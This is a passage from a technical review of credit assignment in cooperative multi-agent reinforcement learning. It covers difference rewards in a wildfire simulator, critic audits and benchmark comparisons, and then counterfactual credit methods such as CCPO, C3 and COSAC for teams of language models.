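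The calculation depended on using the same random draws in both runs. When Moghaddasi repeated it with the fire spreading by independent chance in each run, the variance of the difference reward was 934 times larger. Almost half of the rewards were negative, although suppression can never increase burning in this simulator. An agent trained on these rewards would learn mostly from random differences between the runs.

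Moghaddasi also checked a shortcut that deletes an agent's water or fireline without rechecking which of its teammates' actions the rules allowed. In all 256 sampled cases, the shortcut gave exactly the same reward as replacing the agent's whole action and applying the rules again.

### Accurate predictions, wrong credit

The result for the COMA-style critic is harder to interpret because half of its teams had stopped learning. The program limited the raw scores used to choose each agent's action to between −10 and 10. In four of the eight runs, every raw score in the final policy lay outside these limits, where further training has no effect. Two of these policies had settled on the same fixed action and got identical results on all thirty fires. Removing the limits let most of the teams keep learning, but the burned share was still slightly higher than with the shared reward, 27.3% against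 26.6%, and it was higher for every seed. Twelve other settings for the critic, tried under the earlier rules, also failed to beat the shared reward.

Moghaddasi then used replay to check the credit assigned by the four critics whose teams had not stopped learning. At eight saved moments per critic, the program tried each agent's 20 possible actions and simulated the fire to its end 16 times for each action. Teammates kept their actions for the current step and followed their policies afterwards. The program used the same random draws for all 20 actions.

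The critics predicted the team's return well, explaining 91% to 95% of its variation, but the credit they gave individual actions was 9 to 16 times too large. For moments earlier in the fire and with 64 replays per action, the factor was 20 to 42. The factor rises with more replays because noise inflates the measured credit, and more replays reduce that noise.

Both findings can hold because a single action has so little effect on the whole fire. One critic's predicted returns were typically off by 1.17 percentage points of burn score (with later burning discounted), which is small compared with the variation in returns of about 5.5 points between moments. Much of this error was the same for all 20 actions, so it cancelled in the subtraction and left a typical error of 0.13 points in the credit. But the credit measured by replay was typically only 0.014 points, so giving every action zero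 credit would have produced an error about one-ninth as large.

A critic also learns from very incomplete data, because each step shows the outcome of only the joint action that the team took. Eight agents with 20 actions each have 25.6 billion joint actions, but a training run has about 375,000 steps. Moghaddasi proves that even a perfect fit to the observed returns leaves the values of untried actions undetermined, unless the network's structure constrains them.

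The critics' rankings of actions hardly depended on which type of agent was acting. The same suppression choice clears one cell for a hand crew, clears up to three for a bulldozer, and drops water for an aircraft, yet each critic ranked the 20 actions almost identically for all three. The rankings were just as similar before training. In 19 to 47 of the 64 cases examined for each critic, no action changed the outcome in any of the 16 replays, but the critic still assigned more credit to some actions than to others.

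These findings do not fully explain why the teams learned badly. MAPPO rescales credit before using it, so credit that is 20 times too large for every action would do no harm by itself, provided that better actions still got more credit. Moghaddasi ran 256 replays per action for one critic, but even these were too few to establish the true order of the actions. The nearly identical rankings suggest that the predicted order was wrong, but a partial repair did not help much. In a trial with three seeds, Moghaddasi gave the critic a separate output for each type of agent and also trained it on replayed outcomes of untaken actions. The rankings then differed considerably between types, but the teams still burned more than those with the shared reward.

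These results all come from one simulator and one family of critics. A critic's errors could matter less in a StarCraft battle between teams of three, where one soldier's decision probably changes the result much more than one crew's step changes a large fire.

### When selfish rewards are enough

Selfish rewards beat shared ones in the wildfire simulator and sometimes elsewhere. Le and Ta studied a foraging game in which agents and food items have levels. Agents can collect an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. Under the standard rules, the agents that collect it divide the reward according to their levels.

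Learning from these individual rewards was faster in the standard game. The advantage was largest with three agents and four items on a 15-by-15 grid, where food is hard to find and every method with a shared reward did poorly. Under the selfish reward, an agent that finds food gets a signal about its own behaviour, while a shared reward also goes to a teammate who was wandering elsewhere.

Le and Ta then gave the whole reward for each item to the collector with the highest level, and set the levels so that no agent could collect food alone. The team's total reward did not change. With two agents, the weaker one gained nothing by helping, and the stronger one could not collect food without it. Selfish learners failed in both two-agent scenarios with all four algorithms. In a third scenario with three agents, most of them did better. A difference reward calculated from the team's total would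 be the same under both sets of rules, though Le and Ta did not test one.

One method gives an agent only the rewards of teammates it could have influenced by that time. This resembles Wolpert and Tumer's effect sets. Rewards the agent could not have influenced add only noise, so leaving them out does not change the average update. The method estimates who influences whom by testing whether one agent's next state helps reveal what another agent just did. The table gives average scores over three standard and three winner-take-all scenarios, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results. In the version called IPPO, each agent's critic receives only that agent's observations.

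| Learner | Selfish reward | Shared reward | Rewards of influenced teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The estimated influences brought no improvement in a simplified version of StarCraft. There, a method that used the shared reward throughout did consistently well.

### The case for a shared reward and a better learner

That method, QMIX, is a form of value decomposition, in which a network learns to divide the team's predicted return among the agents. The simplest version, the value decomposition network (VDN), gives each agent a value for each of its actions and trains the sum of the agents' values for their chosen actions to match the team's return. QMIX combines the values more flexibly, provided that the total never falls when one agent's value rises. Under this condition, if each agent picks its own highest-valued action, their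 joint action has the highest predicted return.

The condition aligns the agents' values with the predicted team return, much as a difference reward is aligned with G. It also limits what QMIX can represent. Suppose two cameras choose rooms at the same time and should watch different ones. The better room for each depends on the other's choice, but each camera's values have to rank the rooms without that information.

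MAPPO does not divide the reward. The strongest argument that this is good enough comes from *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021), which tested MAPPO on 23 StarCraft battles. One version of MAPPO won at least as often as QMIX in all of them. With 27 soldiers against 30, it won 94% of the time and QMIX 39%. In six short football exercises, it scored in 66% to 95% of attempts, while QMIX scored in at most 16%.

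A team of 27 soldiers learned to win with a shared reward, so noise from teammates does not always make such a reward unusable in large teams. One likely reason is that agents of the same kind used a single network, so every step of the game supplied 27 examples of how to act. Yu and colleagues did not include difference rewards, and their results leave little room for a better reward to show an advantage, because MAPPO won more than 95% of the time on most of the maps.

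More recent tests are less favourable to value decomposition and COMA. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven algorithms on cooperative tasks with shared rewards, using five runs each. MAA2C is a simpler relative of MAPPO, and QPLEX is a more flexible relative of QMIX. Higher scores are better in every row.

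| Task | MAPPO | MAA2C | QMIX | QPLEX | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 2 agents | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Foraging, 7 agents, large grid | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Covering 8 landmarks | −5,926 | −5,962 | −6,414 | −13,260 | −6,249 |
| Cooking in a cramped kitchen | 280 | 287 | 0 | 87 | 0.2 |
| Cooking in a ring-shaped kitchen | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

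Value decomposition did well with two foragers but failed with seven, while MAPPO and MAA2C held up better as teams grew. COMA was among the worst performers overall, although Papadopoulos and colleagues used default settings for COMA, MAPPO, MAA2C and QMIX.

COMA's poor scores reverse its original result. In the original StarCraft tests, it outperformed a learner whose central critic predicted one value for each state, as MAA2C's does, in all four battles. The later failures could come from the difficulty of predicting a value for every action, which would fit the wildfire audit, so they are weak evidence against difference rewards computed exactly.

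The shared reward also has clear failures. No algorithm found a useful policy for the ring-shaped kitchen, where agents have to complete a long sequence of steps together before they receive any reward. A difference reward might not have helped, because it is also zero until the team first succeeds. These tasks need better exploration, or a reward such as D++ that credits agents for being ready to help.

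The wildfire experiment is the most direct test of whether a good learner makes difference rewards unnecessary, because it trained MAPPO with both the shared reward and the difference reward. Changing only the reward, from shared to difference, cut the burn score by about a fifth. Moghaddasi gave each reward the same number of training steps, but replay also had to simulate the fire again for each agent's treatment, up to eight times per step. Teams with the shared reward could have used that computing time to train for longer. Tumer and Agogino did count simulator runs in their air traffic study, and exact difference rewards still beat the shared reward, though with much simpler learners than MAPPO.

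## Teams of language models

Language models usually work as a team by passing text to one another. For example, one model writes a plan, another follows it, a third checks the result, and a program scores only the final answer. Each agent's action is a whole message, which later agents read before they write their own.

The usual rule of holding the other agents' actions fixed fails here, as it did in the door example. If a program deletes the planner's plan but keeps the solver's recorded answer, the score stays the same and the planner gets no credit. The later agents therefore have to write their outputs again without the plan.

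### Restarting a run from any message

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, point out that text makes it easy to replay a run with one message changed. If a written record contains everything the agents read, it contains everything about the past that can affect the rest of the run. A program can restore the record up to any message, substitute a different one and let the remaining agents continue.

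The record has to include search results, the contents of any memory, and decisions about which agent acts next. If a tool gives random results, the program can call it again, which adds noise but no bias. If an agent has changed a live website, restoring the text does not undo the change, and Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee for such cases.

Even a complete record may not restore a model's exact internal state. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) compares a model's state after it rereads a passage with its state when it first wrote the passage. On standard software the two can differ slightly, because rounding depends on which other requests the software is processing at the time. Chen and colleagues describe the error as close to zero on average. The error should also matter less between messages than within one, because the next agent has to read the text afresh anyway.

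Models also choose their words partly at random, so two runs from the same point can end differently. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) reduces this noise by giving both versions of a run the same random draws, as the wildfire simulator did. The method works only if the tools always return the same result or the program has stored their results.

### Removing an agent

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* computes a difference reward by removing an agent. Its method, CCPO, trains a Thinker, which writes notes on a maths problem, and a Solver, which reads them and writes the answer. For each training problem:

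1. The pair makes four attempts, and a program marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0).
2. The Solver makes four more attempts without any notes.
3. The program pairs each joint attempt with a solo attempt and subtracts the solo score. The Thinker's raw credit is therefore 1, 0 or −1.
4. The program rescales the credits, subtracts their average for that problem and divides by their standard deviation.

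The Solver needs a different reward because only it writes a final answer. If a missing answer counted as wrong, the team's score without the Solver would always be zero, so the Solver's difference reward would equal the shared reward. CCPO instead gives the Solver a blend of the rescaled joint and solo scores. The weight on the joint score grows with the Thinker's past contribution, but it can stay close to one half. For example, if the Thinker's notes have raised the score by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the weight is 0.55.

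The main experiment used GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same problem. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, first with the shared reward and then with CCPO.

| Model | MATH500 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 → 61.0 | 20.0 → 35.0 | 43.9 → 41.6 | 13.6 → 14.7 |
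| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 → 53.4 | 25.0 → 35.0 | 38.7 → 39.5 | 16.5 → 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 → 77.6 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 24.6 → 26.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 → 79.4 | 42.5 → 52.5 | 58.7 → 57.4 | 26.8 → 27.9 |

CCPO did better with every model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on MinervaMath. It did worse in two of the four comparisons on Gaokao2023, one on AMC23, and both on AIME25. Most of these differences are small. The rise on MATH500 from 75.4% to 77.6% is eleven problems, and a score near 76% on that test has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Each figure comes from a single training run. With another training algorithm, GSPO, CCPO lowered the MATH500 score of Olmo 3 7B from 87.0% to 84.4%.

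CCPO also used more computation than the shared reward. Its solo attempts raise the number of messages per problem from eight to twelve and double the number of answers to check. The models trained with the shared reward got no extra training to compensate.

The gains probably don't come from better credit for the Thinker. GRPO already subtracts the average score for the problem, so subtracting the solo score removes little more. Suppose all four joint attempts succeed, along with two of the four solo attempts. Under the shared reward, none of the notes get credit or blame. Under CCPO, the two sets of notes that the program happened to pair with failed solo attempts get credit, and the other two get equal blame, although the Solver used no notes in any solo attempt. Averaging the four solo scores would remove this noise, but the average would cancel in step 4, and the Thinker would get the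 same credit as under the shared reward.

The Solver may account for more of the gain. When the researchers removed the Thinker after training, the Qwen2.5 7B Solver scored 76.0% on MATH500, slightly more than the full pair trained with the shared reward. The Llama 3.1 8B Solver also outscored its shared-reward pair (52.0% against 51.8%), but the Qwen2.5 1.5B Solver did not (56.4% against 60.0%).

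SEPO, another reward in the same study, uses less compute because it needs no solo attempts. The two models rate themselves and each other, and the ratings slightly adjust a shared reward. SEPO matched or beat CCPO on MATH500 in all three tests that included both.

### Removal in a radiology team

Removal did worse than the shared reward in a medical task. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026) trained four agents to write reports on chest X-rays. Three agents describe the left, right and central regions, and a fourth combines their descriptions into a report. All four start as copies of MedGemma-4B, a medical model, and train together, but each has its own parameters. The team's score measures how closely the report's findings and wording match those of a reference report.

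To calculate a regional agent's difference reward, the program deletes that agent's description, has the fourth agent write the report again, and subtracts the new report's score from the team score. The fourth agent receives the team score. The table compares this method with giving every agent the team score, on two collections of X-rays. Higher is better for all three measures of clinical accuracy.

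| Measure | MIMIC-CXR, removal | MIMIC-CXR, shared | IU X-ray, removal | IU X-ray, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph (findings and their locations) | 0.292 | 0.316 | 0.349 | 0.365 |
| CheXbert (14 common labels) | 0.518 | 0.556 | 0.478 | 0.516 |
| GREEN (a language model's grade) | 0.369 | 0.398 | 0.614 | 0.659 |

The shared reward also did better on all four measures of wording in both collections. Training mattered more than the choice of reward, since the same four-agent team scored only 0.309 on CheXbert for MIMIC-CXR before training.

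Baba and colleagues suggest that the shortened input is unfamiliar to the fourth agent, which always gets three descriptions in normal use. The reward then depends on how well the fourth agent handles the shortened input, as well as on what the missing description contributed.

A regional agent should not learn to prefer worse descriptions from poor coping alone, because the subtracted score does not depend on what that agent wrote. But the extra report adds noise, and an unfamiliar input may add more. In a team of four, teammates may add too little noise to the shared reward to make the subtraction worthwhile. Measuring the variance of both rewards would test this explanation.

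### Why removal distorts comparisons between agents

Chen and colleagues object that removal measures the value of an agent's presence, not of a particular message. Suppose a planner writes plan P or plan Q equally often, and a checker writes note R or note S equally often. The team succeeds 40% of the time without a plan and 60% of the time without a note.

| Message | Success rate | Credit against the agent's average | Credit against removal |
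|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 70% | +10 | +30 |
| Plan Q | 50% | −10 | +10 |
| Note R | 65% | +5 | +5 |
| Note S | 55% | −5 | −5 |

Removal adds 20 points to the credit for each plan and nothing to the credit for the notes. It still ranks P above Q and R above S, but the worse plan now gets more credit than the better note. Running the team more times does not correct this, because the shift is not a sampling error.

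The shift matters most when a designer compares credit across agents, for example to find messages that need improving. It matters less in CCPO's training, because subtracting the average credit for each problem removes most of a constant shift. A designer deciding whether to keep the planner would want to know the value of its presence.

To measure the shift, Chen and colleagues deleted the opening message of a three-agent team on 150 problems. In 52 cases, the message had an above-average influence on the final answer and the alternatives differed in score. The shift in these cases had an average size of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it went in both directions, so the signed average was only +0.02. Part of the 0.20 must be noise, because the success rate with the message present came from 16 runs, which gives a standard error of up to 0.125.

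### Replacing one message

C3, the method Chen and colleagues propose, compares a message with others the same agent might have written:

1. The program restores the record up to the point where the agent is about to write.
2. The agent writes several alternative messages from the same input.
3. The remaining agents finish the run one or more times for each alternative, and the program averages the scores.
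4. Each alternative's credit is its average score minus the mean for the other alternatives.

This is close to the aristocrat utility, but it uses a sample of messages because listing every possible action is impossible when the actions are text.

In training, a Reasoner writes two plans for each problem, and an Actor writes four answers based on each plan. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Suppose three answers based on plan P and one based on plan Q are right. The plans average 0.75 and 0.25. Each plan's credit is its average minus the other's, so P gets +0.5 and Q gets −0.5. Each answer's credit is its score minus the average of the other three answers based on the same plan. For plan P, each right answer gets 1 − 2/3 ≈ +0.33 and the wrong one gets 0 − 1 = −1. The same eight scores provide credit for both agents, and the team writes ten messages, whereas eight separate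 runs would need sixteen.

Chen and colleagues checked how accurately C3 assigned credit on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, without training it further. They took 100 problems with four alternative plans each and ranked the plans by their average scores over 16 runs. C3's ranking, from four separate runs per plan, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with this reference (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). A second set of 16 runs reached only 0.73, so C3's agreement with the reference was close to the highest one could expect. A critic that predicted each plan's score from the text reached 0.29.

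These averages leave out problems where a method gave all four plans the same score. The critic was a small text model trained on 400 other problems, and it needed no runs on the problems it ranked. Training it on two or four times as much data did not close the gap. A larger critic might do better, but the wildfire critics had a similar weakness.

For n alternatives with c runs each, the sampling variance of one credit is

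σ²n / (c(n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of a single run's score after a given message. The number of agents does not appear in this formula, but C3 still became less reliable in longer chains. The table shows the rank correlation between credits from two halves of the data, with two runs per alternative in each half, for the first message in the chain.

| Agents in the chain | Rank correlation | Variance of the messages' true values | Noise variance of a four-run average |
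|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

The noise roughly doubles from two agents to ten, while the variance of the true values falls by a factor of about 25. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, so its wording hardly affects the result. If S is the variance of the true values and N is the noise variance in the last column, the expected correlation is S/(S + 2N). By this formula, the ten-agent chain would need roughly 110 runs per alternative in each half, instead of two, to match the two-agent result. C3's credit is "exact" in that it involves no learned prediction, but estimating it for a message with little effect still takes many runs.

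Chen and colleagues then trained the Reasoner and Actor with C3, with MAPPO and its central critic, and with MAGRPO. MAGRPO gives every message in a run the same credit, based on how the run's score compares with the scores of other runs on the same problem. The table shows the percentage of MATH500 problems solved under two limits on message length.

| Training | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
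| None | – | 88.5 |
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 88.9 |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 89.0 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 89.5 |

Under the short limit, C3 beat MAGRPO by 8.28 points across five training runs, with a 95% interval of 7.48 to 9.08. The two showed no statistically significant difference on the three other test sets. Under the longer limit, C3 led by half a point, and the untrained model did better than any trained team had under the short limit. Much of the 8.28-point lead may therefore come from learning to finish within 512 tokens.

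The results for the longer limit come from one trained model per method. MAGRPO's figure is from before its training collapsed. After the collapse, it solved only 1.9% of the problems. C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO. None of the training runs used a removal reward, so they do not show how much harm the shift does in practice.

### Estimating credit without new scores

Replay is expensive when each score is expensive, for instance when a large model has to judge the result. *COSAC* estimates credit from scores the team already has. It extends the aristocrat utility to agents that act in turn, with agent k's credit given by

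E[R | a₁, …, aₖ] − E[R | a₁, …, aₖ₋₁]

Here R is the team's score, a₁ to aₖ are the messages so far, and E is an average over what might follow. The subtracted baseline is the expected score just before agent k writes, averaged over everything agent k might write and every way later agents might respond. In the door example, if A opens the door half the time, the expected total is 2 before A acts and 3 once the door is open. Opening the door therefore earns +1 and taking the coin earns −1. C3 estimates the same quantity by running the team again.

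In *COSAC*, each agent's baseline is the previous agent's expected score. The paper proves that, once the later agents' responses are averaged out, this baseline gives the smallest average squared credit of any baseline that depends only on earlier messages. This choice of baseline also gives the credits for a run a simple sum, unlike ordinary difference rewards. They add up to the expected score of the run's messages minus the team's average score.

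To avoid new scores, COSAC assumes that the team's score is approximately a sum with one term per agent:

R ≈ φ₁(a₁) + φ₂(a₂) + … + φ_K(a_K)

The calculation then has four steps:

1. The team does the task several times, and the program scores each final result once.
2. The program sorts each agent's messages into a few categories, such as the answer chosen, or groups of similar texts.
3. Ridge regression, a form of curve fitting that keeps the fitted values small, gives each category a value so that the sums come close to the actual scores.
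4. Later agents write several imagined continuations for each message, and the program scores these with the fitted values.

The terms for earlier agents cancel, leaving the value of the agent's own message minus its average value, plus the change that the message causes in the average value of later messages. Suppose a right answer is worth 0.2 from agent 1 and 0.3 from agent 2, and wrong answers are worth nothing. Agent 1 is right half the time. Agent 2 is right 80% of the time when agent 1 is right and 60% of the time overall. A right answer then gives agent 1 a credit of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.10 directly and 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.06 through its influence on agent 2.

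If the score is such a sum and the fit is exact, the credit has no bias. This assumption fails when the score depends on combinations. In one test, two agents each picked one of four numbers, and the team gained a point if both were odd or both even and lost a point otherwise. A sum of separate terms cannot describe this rule. Adding a term for every pair of numbers cut the error in the second agent's credit from 1.74 to 0.64. It also lowered regret, the reward lost while learning, from 0.144 to 0.084, while MAGRPO's regret was 0.104. When the score was a simple sum, the extra terms raised regret from 0.160 to 0.183, because the program had more values to fit from the same data.

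In a larger game with a known formula for the score, each agent picked one of four actions after seeing the earlier picks. With 16 agents and an additive score, the squared error of COSAC's credit was one-thirtieth of MAGRPO's and about half of C3's. In learning tests that also included scores with interactions, MAGRPO had slightly lower regret than COSAC with two agents (0.116 against 0.125), but COSAC had lower regret with ten (0.102 against 0.125). C3 had the highest regret at every team size because its extra scoring left it fewer updates within the same budget.

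The first language-model experiment in *COSAC* used ten multiple-choice science questions from the ARC dataset, chosen because the untrained team disagreed on them. Four copies of Qwen3-0.6B answered in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. One question asked which material spreads out to fill a larger container, and the agents answered air, water, water and air. MAGRPO gave all four a credit of −0.016. COSAC gave the first and fourth agents, which were correct, +0.040 and +0.138, and gave the other two −0.109 each.

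When the reward required the agents to agree on the right answer, the average reward during training was 0.721 with COSAC and 0.663 with MAGRPO. When the reward only counted right answers, COSAC's average was only slightly higher (0.757 against 0.738), and MAGRPO had the higher reward at the end of training. Each team trained on a single question, so the test measures how fast a team learns that question, not whether it gets better at science.

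The coding test used ten short programming tasks and a team of four Qwen3-1.7B models (a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer). The average reward during training was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with MAGRPO, so COSAC had 61% less regret. One task, converting degrees to radians, produced 81% of the gain. Without that task, COSAC had 24% less regret. It did better than MAGRPO on three of the other nine tasks, tied on two and did worse on four. In 22 of 30 paired runs, both methods reached the same final reward.

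COSAC also used a learning rate four times MAGRPO's in the coding test, to compensate for its smaller credits. The ARC experiment used AdamW, a training algorithm that largely cancels differences in the overall size of the credits. If the coding experiment used it too, the higher rate gave COSAC larger learning steps than MAGRPO, which could explain some of its speed.

### What each method holds fixed and what it costs

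| Method | Held fixed | Extra work | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | The problem | A solo answer and a score for each joint attempt | Noise from unrelated solo attempts |
| Removal in radiology | The other regional descriptions | A new report and a score for each regional agent | Unfamiliar input and a newly written report |
| C3 | All text before the message | Later messages and a score for each continuation | Too few runs, or anything missing from the record |
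| COSAC | All text before the message | Later messages, but no new scores | A poor fit between the sum and the real score |

COSAC reduces the number of scores needed, but not the amount of text generated. In the ARC test, with eight runs, four agents and four continuations per message, the imagined continuations added 192 messages to the 32 in the original runs. C3 had only two runs per round in that test, to keep the number of scores roughly equal, and its average reward was 0.564 when the agents had to agree. Chen and colleagues counted training tokens instead, and C3 appeared efficient by that measure. C3 therefore makes more sense when checking an answer takes almost no resources, and COSAC when each score takes a lot.

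Storing results can also reduce the number of model calls needed for replay. *COLLATOR* (2026) changes one field in a coordinating model's instructions to its workers and reuses the stored results of any worker calls that the change does not affect. The credit can also guide changes to prompts instead of models. Malenfant replays a team with and without a query to a teammate, accounting for the cost of the query, and uses the resulting credit to choose the next prompt.

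### How large the tests were

The trained teams had two to four agents, and the largest models had 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues measured credit in a chain of ten agents but trained teams of only two and three. The radiology team had the most realistic task, and the shared reward did better on it.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (May 2026), a survey, lists C3 as the only method in its collection that gives counterfactual credit to individual messages. The survey notes that the computation required grows with the length of the run and the number of messages. With four alternatives per message and four runs per alternative, replaying every message separately takes 760 new messages for a ten-message chain and 79,600 for a 100-message chain.
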